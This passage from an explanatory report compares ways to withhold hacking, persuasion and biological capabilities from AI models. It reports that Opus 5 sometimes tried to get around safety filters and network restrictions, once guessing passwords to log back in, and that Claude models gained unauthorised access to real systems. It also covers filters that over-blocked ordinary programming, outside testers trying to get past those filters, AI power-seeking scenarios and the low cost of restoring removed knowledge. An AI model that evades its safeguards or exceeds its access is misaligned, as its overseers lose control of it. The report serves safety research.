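Opus 5 and Mythos 5 score almost the same at finding flaws, but this is limited evidence that discovery doesn't depend on skill at exploits, because the OSS-Fuzz test may be too easy to reveal a difference. There are known ways to crash every target, and a model scores by causing any crash that involves the misuse of memory. Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Opus 5 each scored on 76 to 80 percent of targets. The rest may be very hard or impossible, in which case all three models have found nearly everything there is to find. The test also gives no extra credit for finding a subtle flaw that human experts have missed.

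Anthropic also interprets the Firefox results as a sign that Opus 5 finds flaws nearly as well as Mythos 5, because Opus 5 made at least partial progress in 87.2 percent of attempts, compared with 90.0 percent for Mythos 5. This seems mistaken, because the test supplies the crashes. Partial progress therefore measures how well a model begins an exploit, not whether it could have found the flaw.

Older models give better evidence that a model can have one of the two skills without the other. According to Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, all the models they tested on ExploitBench could trigger the flaws, which shows that the flaws are real, but only those from Opus 4.6 onwards made any progress towards control of the program. In their tests, only Mythos Preview could reliably get past the barrier that keeps such flaws from affecting the rest of the browser.

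Skill at exploits does make a model better at defensive work, however. A model that suspects a flaw can check by trying to exploit it, and Epoch AI thinks this is partly why Mythos Preview raised relatively few false alarms. The skill also helps in deciding what to repair first. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, two companies that used Mythos Preview on their own software, found that it could combine several minor flaws into a serious attack, which showed them which minor flaws mattered. A model without this skill would still be useful, but human engineers would have to do more work to confirm each flaw it reported.

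A developer who could remove only one of the two skills, finding vulnerabilities or developing exploits, should remove exploit development. Many vulnerabilities are already public and some owners are slow to patch them, so an attacker who can build exploits doesn't always need to find new flaws. Finding a flaw, however, isn't enough for an attack unless someone can exploit it. Ordinary programming customers would also miss exploit development less.

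Removing a model's ability to build new exploits wouldn't make it unable to break into computers. The AI Security Institute's simulated networks contain outdated software, configuration mistakes and reused passwords. Intruders can exploit these weaknesses with known methods, which probably explains why Opus 5 did so well there despite being worse at building new exploits. The institute concluded that Opus 5 can attack small company networks with weak security once it has access to them. A model that plans well, understands computer systems and keeps trying different approaches may need few other skills to do this, and customers want the same qualities in a programmer.

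### Blocking requests instead

Because Opus 5 still had considerable hacking skill after training, Anthropic also restricts what users can do with it. A first filter examines the model's internal activity during every conversation and passes suspicious cases to a separate AI model, which decides whether to block them. Users may ask Opus 5 to find vulnerabilities in source code, the readable text that programmers write, but the filters block requests to find them in finished programs without the source code, to break into systems or to write exploits. Security professionals can apply to have these restrictions lifted.

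Request filters can separate uses that are hard to separate through training. Finding a flaw in source code takes similar skills to finding one in a compiled program. But people who have the source code often wrote it, while Anthropic considers searching a compiled program to be more commonly an attacker's technique. By allowing searches of source code and blocking searches of compiled programs, the company permits much of the useful work without having to remove any skill from the model.

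The filters also have trouble separating useful work from hacking. When Anthropic ran Fable 5 on FrontierBench, a set of 74 hard tasks in science and engineering, the safeguards flagged 42 percent of its requests, across 26 percent of attempts, and passed them to Opus 4.8. Fable 5 scored 33.7 percent, while Opus 5, whose filters flagged only 5 percent of requests, scored 44.4 percent. Some of the blocked requests may have concerned biology rather than hacking, and the handovers may not explain the whole difference in scores. But Fable 5's filters also blocked far more ordinary defensive programming than Opus 5's did. Customers lose useful work when a filter flags too many programming requests as hacking, just as they would if training had removed too much of the skill that programming and hacking share.

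The filters on Opus 5 have withstood a fair amount of testing. One company, Trajectory Labs, spent about 100 hours trying to get around them and completed a single hacking task, using a method that Anthropic doesn't expect to work on other tasks. A second company spent 16 hours without success. Anthropic doesn't expect the filters to be perfect, and determined criminals can spend far longer trying to get around them.

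OpenAI has made a similar choice with GPT-6 Astra, whose public version refuses advanced requests about hacking. Both companies withhold the ability without removing it. Incidents in 2026 showed that Claude models could attack real systems without further training when their safeguards were off. On 30 July, Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. Anthropic had turned off their hacking safeguards for a test, and a configuration mistake at an outside testing firm left them connected to the internet. In a separate test by the AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions online with its safeguards off.

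Withholding also works less well against the model itself than against its users. While monitoring its own staff's use of Opus 5, Anthropic found that the model tried to get around safety filters or network restrictions to finish a task in fewer than one in 10,000 of the monitored responses. The model seemed to be pursuing the user's goal rather than one of its own. In one case, an unfinished version was accidentally logged out of a service and tried to get back in by guessing common passwords.

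## Persuasion and manipulation in large experiments with language models

A developer can at least try to keep an AI from hacking by leaving out the ability to build exploits, which most programmers never need. Persuasion has no similar step to leave out, because a salesperson and a swindler both work out what someone cares about, answer objections and ask for a decision. The swindler differs in being dishonest, so a developer who wants a useful persuader that can't manipulate people has to separate honest influence from dishonest influence. Several large experiments with human participants provide evidence on whether that is possible.

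### Where persuasion becomes manipulation

Persuasion, in the broad sense, is any influence that aims to change what a person believes or does. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) treats manipulation as the harmful part of persuasion. Rational persuasion offers facts and reasons, is open about its goal and lets the person think it over. Manipulation bypasses or weakens the person's reasoning. Coercion differs from both because it removes options by force.

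Philosophers disagree about what makes influence manipulative. Some say the manipulator deceives someone by giving them a false belief or, in Robert Noggle's broader version, some other "faulty mental state", such as fear out of proportion to the danger. Others say manipulation bypasses reasoning, as when flattery changes a person's mind without giving them anything to assess. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, who write about online technology, emphasise the hidden exploitation of people's weaknesses. The same act can be manipulative on one account but not on another. For example, a charity deceives nobody when it shows a genuine photograph of a hungry child to a donor it knows is prone to guilt, but it does exploit a weakness.

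Falsehood is the easiest of these to measure in a model's output, because a fact-checker can count the false statements in a transcript. The count only roughly measures deception, since a model can say something false by mistake or mislead with true statements. Attempts to bypass reasoning are harder to detect. Akbulut and colleagues used a language model to detect eight tactics, including appeals to guilt, false urgency and attempts to make people doubt their own perception. Its accuracy was 95 percent on clear examples but only 57 percent on a set with many borderline ones. The output alone is not enough to identify exploitation of a weakness, because that depends on the reader. For example, a warning about pensions that informs one person may panic another.

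### What makes a model persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a model for about nine minutes on average, and rated it again. The persuasive effect is the difference in average final agreement between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

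Personalized arguments and larger models, two common fears about AI persuasion, mattered less than one might expect. Giving a model personal information about the participant added 0.43 points on average, and using ten times as much computing power in pretraining added about 1.6. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently after pretraining.

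Facts made a larger difference. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Some strategies from psychology, such as appealing to the participant's moral values, moved opinion less than the simple instruction did. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points.

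If a developer kept a model from becoming persuasive, others might be able to reverse this quite easily. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict which reply would change a participant's mind most, then had the persuader write at least 12 replies at each turn and send the best one. This raised the effect of a small open model with 8 billion weights from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. The main obstacle is getting the data, because the second model learned from 56,283 conversations with real people.

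### More persuasive and less accurate

In fact-checking, 81 percent of the models' claims were rated accurate, but the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. Instructing the newer GPT-4o to supply facts reduced its share of accurate claims from 78 to 62 percent. The newer version was also 12.5 percentage points less accurate than the older, less persuasive one. Choosing the most persuasive of many replies reduced accuracy less, by about 2 percentage points in the open models.

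There are two possible reasons for this. False claims may be more persuasive than true ones, in which case a truthful model would always be at a disadvantage. Or a model pushed to produce many claims may run out of true ones and start making mistakes. A truthful model would then lose only the claims it couldn't support.

The evidence favours the second explanation. When the researchers instructed a large Llama model to use fabricated information, it was no more persuasive than when it received the ordinary instruction to supply facts. This is a weak test, because the instruction to fabricate raised the share of false claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But across all the conditions, conversations with more false claims were no more persuasive once the researchers took the total number of claims into account.

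These figures allow a rough estimate of how much less persuasive a model would be if it made no false claims. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training would move opinion by 15.9 points. In those conditions, models made about 22 claims per conversation, of which about 30 percent, or between six and seven, were false. If each claim adds 0.3 points, leaving out the false ones would reduce the effect by about 2 points, and the model would keep nearly nine-tenths of it. This calculation assumes that the claims cause the persuasion, which the data don't establish.

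### Debaters, canvassers and donations

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared leading models with people who are good at persuasion. Their 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The participants they tried to persuade were not told whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The figures are points on the same kind of 0 to 100 scale:

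| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---:|---:|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. They made more factual claims afterwards, but the improvement in their persuasiveness was not statistically significant.

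The AI's advantage came from how much it could say. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its claims per conversation fell from 37 to 12 and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. A developer could impose the same limits on conversations about politics or money. The model would still have the ability, but most customers would lose very little, since few people need advice on how to vote that quickly.

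The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, which suggests that false claims also persuade people. The share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up, so they couldn't tell when a persuader was unreliable. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better than paid human persuaders at steering people towards both right and wrong answers in an online quiz.

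It is also unclear why making more claims persuades people more. Hackenburg and colleagues could not tell from the 2026 experiments whether each claim adds a little persuasion, whether a longer list is more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person, or whether people treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. If the last explanation is right, even a large number of true claims persuades partly by bypassing people's reasoning, which would make it a form of manipulation on the bypassing account.

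In the final experiment, which involved real money, Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children for seven years. Claude was told to share concrete facts about what donations achieve. Participants could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a conversation about an unrelated topic, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and Claude raised it by 21.3 pence.

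Most of these effects fade. In a follow-up five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation after four and a half months. A system trying to build a loyal following would therefore have to keep talking to people. Fading offers less protection when the system needs to persuade someone only once, for example to hand over a password.

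### What remains when falsehood is forbidden

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested honesty more directly. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and GPT-4o then argued either for it or against it. Three of the experiments used different versions of the model. The table shows the change in belief on a scale of 0 to 100, with the share of clearly false claims in brackets:

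| Version of GPT-4o | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Almost no safeguards | +13.6 (26.5%) | −12.1 (11.8%) |
| Standard | +11.9 (22.8%) | −12.9 (4.5%) |
| Standard, with orders to be truthful | +4.6 (5.9%) | −11.0 (4.0%) |

About nine in ten of the theories were false. Telling the model to be truthful reduced its effect by roughly two-thirds when it was promoting them, but by only about 15 percent when it was arguing against them, and the smaller reduction was not statistically significant. Honesty therefore seems to make a persuader only slightly less effective when the facts support its position.

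The instruction was less effective at preventing manipulation than it appears from the table. Part of the fall in the model's persuasive effect came from conversations in which it didn't really argue for the theory. When it did argue for the theory, it kept about 64 percent of its effect, because a selection of true facts can still mislead. A rule against false statements is therefore weaker than a rule against deception.

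Other results are more reassuring. After a model told participants that it had misled them and corrected its false claims, their belief in the theories fell below its starting level. A newer model, GPT-5.2, almost entirely refused to promote the theories.

Akbulut and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, tested manipulation itself, using Gemini 3 Pro and 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave their view of a public policy, divided an imaginary investment between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two invented health supplements. Some then read information cards that favoured one option. The others talked to Gemini, which had a hidden goal of steering them towards one option. In one group, its instructions were to use manipulative tactics. In the other, they were not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. The table shows how many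 of the people who had initially leaned the other way changed sides, calculated from the study's counts and odds ratios:

| Subject | Information cards | AI with orders not to deceive | AI with orders to manipulate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

Telling Gemini to manipulate people made no statistically significant difference to how many changed sides on policy or investment. When told not to deceive, Gemini still had about four-fifths of the advantage over the cards that manipulation gave it on policy, and nine-tenths on investment. Manipulation did help somewhat with people who already leaned towards the investment Gemini was promoting.

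On health, by contrast, only the manipulative version did better than the cards. This could mean that honest health advice is less persuasive, but participants also found Gemini repetitive and unhelpful on this subject, and Akbulut and colleagues suspect that its built-in health safeguards partly caused this. The cards were also unusually persuasive.

The model told not to deceive still hid its goal, and 8.8 percent of its replies on public policy contained a manipulative tactic, compared with 30.3 percent in the other group. The experiment shows that more manipulation gains little, but it doesn't show how well a completely open persuader would do.

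### Setting a limit on manipulation

These findings make it hard for a developer to decide how much manipulation is too much. DeepMind published results from these tests with Gemini 3 Pro, and other developers also discuss manipulation when they release models. A developer could limit how often a model uses manipulative tactics or how much it changes people's minds, but Akbulut and colleagues found that one doesn't reliably predict the other. People's beliefs changed less in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt. A limit on tactics could allow a very effective manipulator that rarely uses the eight on the list, while a limit on effect could rule out a model that changes people's minds by teaching them well.

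Google DeepMind (2026) notes in its summary of the study that success in one domain does not predict success in another, so one test isn't enough for either kind of limit. The European Union's AI Act sets its limit by harm, banning subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. This limit is difficult to apply before release, because researchers can't ethically cause such harm in an experiment.

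A limit on tactics also concerns what a model tends to do, and none of these experiments removed the ability to manipulate. The order to be truthful was part of the model's instructions, and anyone who writes the instructions can leave it out. Removing the ability may not be possible without damaging honest persuasion, because a model has to recognise false claims to avoid them. A model that can do this and knows what convinces people has most of what it needs to choose a convincing lie.

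### Jobs that pay for persuasion

The high rating for persuasion in chief executives' work doesn't distinguish honest persuasion from manipulation. For many jobs, the honest kind is enough:

- **Teaching** needs only honest persuasion, because a student who comes to believe something false has been badly served. The same goes for correcting conspiracy beliefs, where the truthful model did nearly as well as the others.
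- **Health advice** should need only the honest kind, since its purpose is to help patients make good decisions. The supplement experiment leaves open whether an honest adviser would change fewer minds.
- **Fundraising** can rely on facts about what donations achieve, as Claude's did.
- **Sales** can be honest when the product is good and customers come back. A seller who meets each customer once, or has a poor product, can earn more by lying.
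- **Negotiation** usually involves keeping secrets, such as the highest price a buyer would pay. Silence about this is compatible with honesty, but bluffing, as some of the AI shopkeepers did, is not.
- **Political campaigning** rewards whoever wins, and voters may not discover a falsehood until after the election.

An honest system could therefore do most of this work. The commercial pressure to manipulate is strongest where a rival can lie and win before anyone finds out. Buyers in those markets might well pay more for a dishonest system, although fraud laws and the risk to their reputations reduce its value.

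### Gaining power by honest persuasion

Removing manipulation may not stop an AI from gaining power through persuasion. Politicians can win office and founders can raise millions without lying. An AI that wants more computing resources might truthfully tell an employee that extra machines would finish the job sooner, and it may get them if it argues better than any human colleague.

The usual reply is that people can still refuse an AI that influences them honestly, because they know what they are agreeing to, can check the facts and can change their minds later. This reply is strong if the AI has to be honest about its goals as well as the facts. An AI that wanted the extra machines to make itself harder to shut down would have to say so, and the employee would almost certainly refuse. The designers would also learn that it was seeking power in a way they hadn't intended.

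The reply is much weaker if honesty only means not saying anything false. Someone who receives 37 claims in 15 minutes can't check them, and true claims can be chosen selectively. An AI that runs in many copies can also keep asking until someone agrees.

People can also gain power through a persuasive AI that never lies, for example by using it in a campaign. In the 2026 paper, Hackenburg and colleagues point out that influence could shift to whoever can afford the best systems, or to the companies that decide which positions their models argue for.

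The way organisations make decisions can provide some protection. If an employee has to request access in writing and wait a day for a second person to approve it, the AI loses the advantage of speed, and both people have time to check what it told them.

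## Removing biological knowledge from models

Biology is the most favourable case for separating dangerous abilities from useful ones. Detailed knowledge of dangerous viruses comes from a small share of scientific writing, and a developer can find much of it by searching for technical terms, whereas almost any novel or news report could contribute to a model's ability to manipulate people. Most customers never ask about virology, so they would lose little if a model knew nothing about it.

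O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, suspect that filtering text out of the training data stops a model from learning precise facts, which it would learn from a small number of documents. They don't expect filtering to prevent tendencies such as producing toxic language, which require no precise knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise says that filtering appears more effective against broad domains of knowledge than against narrower behaviours.

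### Forget and retain domains

To remove knowledge from a model, a developer has to define a forget domain (the tasks on which performance should fall) and a retain domain (the tasks on which it should stay the same). Researchers mostly use harmless forget domains as stand-ins for dangerous ones, partly because the small models they can afford to train would be bad at dangerous tasks anyway.

The table compares the domains in *Deep Ignorance* with those in two other filtering studies, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) and *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026).

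| Study | Models | Forget domain | Retain domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Language models, 6.9 billion weights | Biology related to weapons | General knowledge, ordinary biology |
| Rathi and Radford | Language models, 61 million to 1.8 billion weights | Medicine | Biology and all other subjects |
| Maiwald and colleagues | Protein models, 8 million to 3 billion weights | Viral proteins | All other proteins |

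The part of the retain domain closest to the forget domain is the hardest to protect. Rathi and Radford watched biology closely because it shares so much with medicine. Separating the domains can be harder in real cases. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues point out in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) that the knowledge needed to make vaccines overlaps with the knowledge needed to make biological weapons. They write that where the overlap is large, there may be no method that can separate the two cleanly.

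### Unlearning after training

Unlearning changes a trained model so that it loses selected knowledge. One leading method, RMU, trains the model further on two kinds of text. On text about the subject to be removed, training pushes the model's internal activity towards a random pattern, which leaves its later layers with little usable information. On text about subjects the model should keep, training holds the activity close to what it was before.

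Unlearning saves the developer the cost of training a new model. But *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) notes that capabilities are hard to define and hard to remove without side effects, and that many unlearning methods hide knowledge without removing it.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained models with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia, with biology as the knowledge to be removed. After RMU, a model needed 13 million tokens of further training to match the ordinary model in biology, while a model that had never trained on the articles labelled as biology needed 85 million. The amount of further training needed is a better measure of removal than a test score taken straight after unlearning, which can't distinguish missing knowledge from hidden knowledge.

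### Filtering whole documents

O'Brien and colleagues kept a model from learning the unwanted knowledge by filtering its training data. A language model listed key terms from 24,453 documents on the unwanted subjects, and a program searched the training data for those terms. For the main part of training, the researchers discarded the 8.4 percent of documents that the search flagged. For the last 50 billion of the 550 billion training tokens, they also tried a less strict version, in which a small classifier checked each flagged document and kept the harmless ones. This roughly halved the share removed. All the filtering took less than 1 percent as much computation as training.

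A crude filter like this throws away a lot of good text. According to Shilov and colleagues, it can catch 98 percent of the documents on the unwanted subject, but only 44 percent of what it removes is about that subject.

A model can score 46 percent on the standard multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons by always picking the longest of the four answers, while random guessing would score about 25 percent. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a version of the test in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. On tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading, they did as well as the unfiltered model.

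The filtered models were also much harder to change back. Earlier safeguards on models whose weights are public had failed within several hundred steps of further training. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens, of training on relevant text. Circuit breaking, an unlearning method that scrambles the internal activity produced by harmful text, did slightly better on the multiple-choice questions at first. But it quickly stopped working when the model was trained on encyclopedia articles unrelated to weapons. Training on the same articles had no effect on what the filtered models knew.

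O'Brien and colleagues also tried to make the missing knowledge even harder to restore by training models on the unwanted documents after a language model had rewritten them with false biology. This failed, and often raised scores on the weapons test. They suspect that text which merely sounded biological made the models better at guessing, which is another reason to be careful with small differences on such tests.

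### Filtering single tokens

Unwanted knowledge can also be scattered in fragments across otherwise harmless documents. OpenAI's early model GPT-2 learned some basic French from phrases scattered through English pages. Removing every document that contains such a fragment would also discard a great deal of harmless text.

Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual tokens. They used a sparse autoencoder, an interpretability tool, to find internal features of an existing model that respond to medical content, and used those features to label a sample of text. They then trained a small classifier on this sample and ran it over the whole training set. In one version, the medical tokens stay in the new model's input, but it isn't trained to predict them. In the stricter version, a placeholder replaces each medical token in the input.

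The effect of filtering can be measured by how much it slows learning. If a filtered model predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with a hundredth of the computing, the filter has slowed the learning of medicine by a factor of 100. For the largest models, filtering documents slowed learning by a factor of about 30, and the stricter form of token filtering slowed it by a factor of over 7,000.

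Each further improvement in prediction takes far more computing than the last, so a moderate loss of skill corresponds to an enormous slowdown. The second number therefore doesn't mean that the model was 7,000 times worse at medicine. The models with token filtering scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and their answers to ordinary health questions were correct roughly a tenth as often. One answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Performance fell slightly in biology, with no noticeable drop in other sciences or the humanities.

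A model can learn to refuse questions about a subject that has been filtered from its training data. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions, and the model with the strictest token filtering refused them twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing many more ordinary requests. This is evidence against the objection that a model has to know about a dangerous subject to recognise and refuse questions about it. It seems to be enough for the model to notice that the subject is unfamiliar. The model with document filtering did much worse, because it also refused a large share of harmless requests.

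The classifier needs to be accurate. When Rathi and Radford deliberately added errors to its labels, even a small increase made the filter considerably less effective. A developer can compensate by removing anything remotely suspicious, but the model then performs worse on other subjects too.

### Confining knowledge to parts that can be deleted

Gradient routing accepts that some unwanted text will get through and tries to control where in the model the knowledge ends up. Shilov and colleagues describe an improved version, which works as follows:

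1. Before training, the developer reserves a small part of the model for the forget domain. In the Wikipedia experiment, this was 64 of the 4,096 units in each layer's main processing block, plus one of its 32 attention heads.
2. When the model trains on text labelled as biology, only the reserved weights change.
3. When it trains on text labelled as harmless, the reserved part is switched off, so the rest of the model learns to work without it.
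4. Text without a clear label changes all the weights as usual.
5. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

In the fourth step, most of what the model learns from unlabelled biology seems to go to the reserved part, although it could spread through the whole model. Once the reserved part has begun to specialise, it does most of the processing of similar text, so it also receives most of the changes from training. Shilov and colleagues measured this in a small model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. They left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved part, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, less than 1 percent of the unlabelled amount.

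On Wikipedia, the method removed more biology knowledge than a filter that also discarded all articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. Recovering that knowledge took 92 million tokens in both cases. The method also made the model about 5 percent less efficient at learning everything else.

Roland and colleagues extended the idea to several subjects. Their model has a separate module for each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stands in for a company's private code. Any of the modules can be removed, so one training run yields sixteen versions of the model. A vaccine laboratory could use a version with virology while the public uses one without. Training a separate filtered model for each customer would cost far more.

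They also tested what happens when half the training text has no labels. With the removable modules switched off, the model predicted the unwanted subjects as well as an ordinary model 60 percent of the way through its training. A model trained on filtered text did as well as an ordinary model 85 percent of the way through. Both effects are far smaller than a 7,000-fold slowdown, but the two studies calculate the comparison differently. The unwanted subjects also made up only about 1 percent of Roland's training data, so even an ordinary model had little chance to become good at them.

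### Viral proteins

Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, much as other language models learn from words. Biologists use them to predict how a mutation will change a protein or which parts of it touch when it folds. Developers usually publish the weights, and some have left viral material out of the training data as a precaution, as they did for Evo 2 and ESM3-open.

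Maiwald and colleagues trained models from one such family, ESM-2, in five sizes. Their strictest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives from the training data, and their narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans. They trained every model on about 315 billion tokens.

Filtering viral proteins out of the training data left performance on other proteins nearly unchanged, but it reduced performance on viral proteins, and the reduction was greater in larger models. For mutations, the test was how well each model's predictions correlated with laboratory measurements. Without the filter, the correlation for viral proteins was 0.196 higher in the largest model than in the smallest. With the filter, it was only 0.071 higher. For other proteins, the difference was 0.23 with or without the filter.

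For models with 650 million weights, the narrowest filter removed only 0.11 percent of the data but had nearly two-thirds of the effect of removing 4.8 percent. The damage was also mostly limited to the virus families removed from the data. This is some evidence that abilities can be separated, since the models didn't work out the missing families from the others.

However, most of the effect came from a single family, the retroviruses, which include HIV. On mutations, it was the only family for which the researchers could be confident that the largest model had become worse. The influenza family hardly changed. The unfiltered models were best at retroviruses, so the filter had the most skill to remove there. An average over all viruses can therefore make a filter look moderately effective against every family when it is very effective against one and does little against the rest.

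### Why filtering has more effect on larger models

Rathi and Radford, Roland's team and Maiwald's team all found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models on the forget domain widened as the models grew. One might instead expect a more capable model to fill in the missing knowledge.

Roland and colleagues suggest an explanation. A small model gets better at virology papers mostly by learning grammar, common words and the usual form of a scientific article, all of which it can learn from other text. Once a larger model has learned these things, it can improve further only by learning virology. A filter removes the text needed to learn virology but leaves enough to learn the rest.

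A simple calculation shows how the slowdown grows. Suppose the loss on the forget domain falls with computing C as C^(−a) for unfiltered models and more slowly, as C^(−b), for filtered ones. (Here C is a multiple of some starting amount at which both do equally well.) An unfiltered model matches the filtered one when it has used only C^(b/a), so the slowdown is:

C / C^(b/a) = C^(1 − b/a)

If b is half of a, the slowdown is the square root of C, so using 100 times as much computing makes the slowdown 10 times larger.

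Filtered models still improve in the forget domain as they grow, but more slowly than unfiltered ones. A large enough filtered model could therefore know more about that domain than a small unfiltered one. The risk depends on what the model can do, even if an unfiltered model of the same size could do more.

Nobody has shown that the trend continues in models as large as today's leading ones. Rathi and Radford say it might reverse, because a very capable model might learn a dangerous subject from the few examples that filtering misses.

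### Why recovery is cheap

Restoring the lost performance of the largest protein model took between 14 and 24 billion billion calculations, which Maiwald and colleagues estimate would cost $47 to $79. They also estimate that undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100. That filter withstood 10,000 steps of training, which is impressive compared with earlier safeguards, but a run of that length costs about $50. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands.

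Recovery takes much less training than the original run because the filtered model has already learned the general structure of language or proteins and lacks only the missing subject. Someone who has the missing data can also train on that alone, rather than on a full dataset in which it is a small fraction. The largest protein model recovered within 1.4 billion tokens, less than half a percent of the number used in its original training.

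This also explains how a model can show a 7,000-fold slowdown and still recover the knowledge with a modest amount of retraining. The slowdown measures how much the model failed to learn from data that didn't contain the subject, and is a poor measure of how fast it would learn from data that did. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, undoing the strictest token filtering took 13 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, and undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as many.

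It is uncertain whether bigger models will be expensive to restore. In Maiwald and colleagues' protein models, both the cost of recovery and the share of the original training it required rose with size. In Rathi and Radford's models, the share fell. The results may differ partly because Rathi and Radford gave larger models more training data, while Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount. When larger models get more data, the recovery cost could grow and still be a shrinking share of the total. Even if the cost rises steeply with size, it starts at a few dollars.

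The data may be a bigger obstacle than the computing. The documents and test questions used in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, which also cover subjects other than biology, cost over $200,000 to produce, thousands of times the price of the computing. Material that would actually help someone build a weapon should be even harder to collect, because recognising it takes rare expertise. Protein models mostly lack this protection because the sequences are in public databases. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers may also need to control access to the models or the data.

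If a model's weights stay on the developer's servers, how hard it is to restore the removed knowledge matters less, because outsiders can't retrain the model unless they steal the weights. Filtering then mainly protects against users who talk the model out of its refusals, since a model can't reveal what it never learned.

### Inferring the knowledge or looking it up

None of the models in these studies was capable enough to show whether a leading system could infer what its developers had left out. *UnUnlearning* (2024) illustrates this worry with a developer who removes every mention of what a bomb is from a model that still contains the ordinary chemistry needed to construct one.

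Experiments show that models can make inferences of this general kind. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers trained a model only on the distances between an unnamed city and other cities. The model could then identify the city as Paris and answer questions about it. In *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), GPT-4o used descriptions of several fictional chatbots from its training to infer which one had written a piece of text. The smaller GPT-4o mini showed no sign of this ability, so the ability may improve with model size.

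These tasks were much easier than reconstructing a science. The researchers put all the clues about Paris in one small collection, and geometry determines the answer. Much of biology can't be deduced from general principles, because it depends on what particular experiments found. A model might well infer a missing definition or the logic of a method but still lack the measurements needed to make the method work.

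Looking up the missing information is a simpler way around a filter. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it about as well as unfiltered ones. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but it stopped working after further training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) makes the same point about models that can search the internet.

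O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a search engine can find the information, a person could find it too, so the model adds little. This is a fair answer if the concern is a human criminal with modest ambitions, but it is much weaker if the concern is an AI acting for itself, which only needs to be able to use a search engine. Such an AI might even pay for its own retraining if it had access to its weights. Recovering the removed knowledge costs less than $100, and the best AI shopkeepers made thousands of simulated dollars in a year.

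### Pathogens and power

Knowledge of pathogens may not help an AI much in seeking power. A pathogen can kill people, but it doesn't give an AI money, computing resources or access to anything. An AI could use one as a threat, or release one if it no longer needed people to keep its machines running. If it still depended on human workers and power stations, releasing one would damage its own supplies.

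Removing biological knowledge blocks only the plans that require it. The AI shopkeepers' schemes used no biology, and hacking into a server requires none. These studies are therefore much better evidence that developers can reduce one kind of mass harm, especially by human criminals, than that they can build a useful system that can't gain power.

Even if a plan requires a virologist, an AI with money could try to hire one. It would have to hide the purpose of the work from someone well qualified to guess it, which requires skill at planning and deception rather than knowledge of viruses.

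## Removing planning and strategic skill instead of knowledge

Removing a model's skill at planning and deception would block many more routes to power than removing its knowledge of viruses. But the methods that worked for removing biology knowledge may not work on skills, because they rely on a fairly clear boundary between what a model should learn and what it shouldn't.

### Where strategic skill comes from

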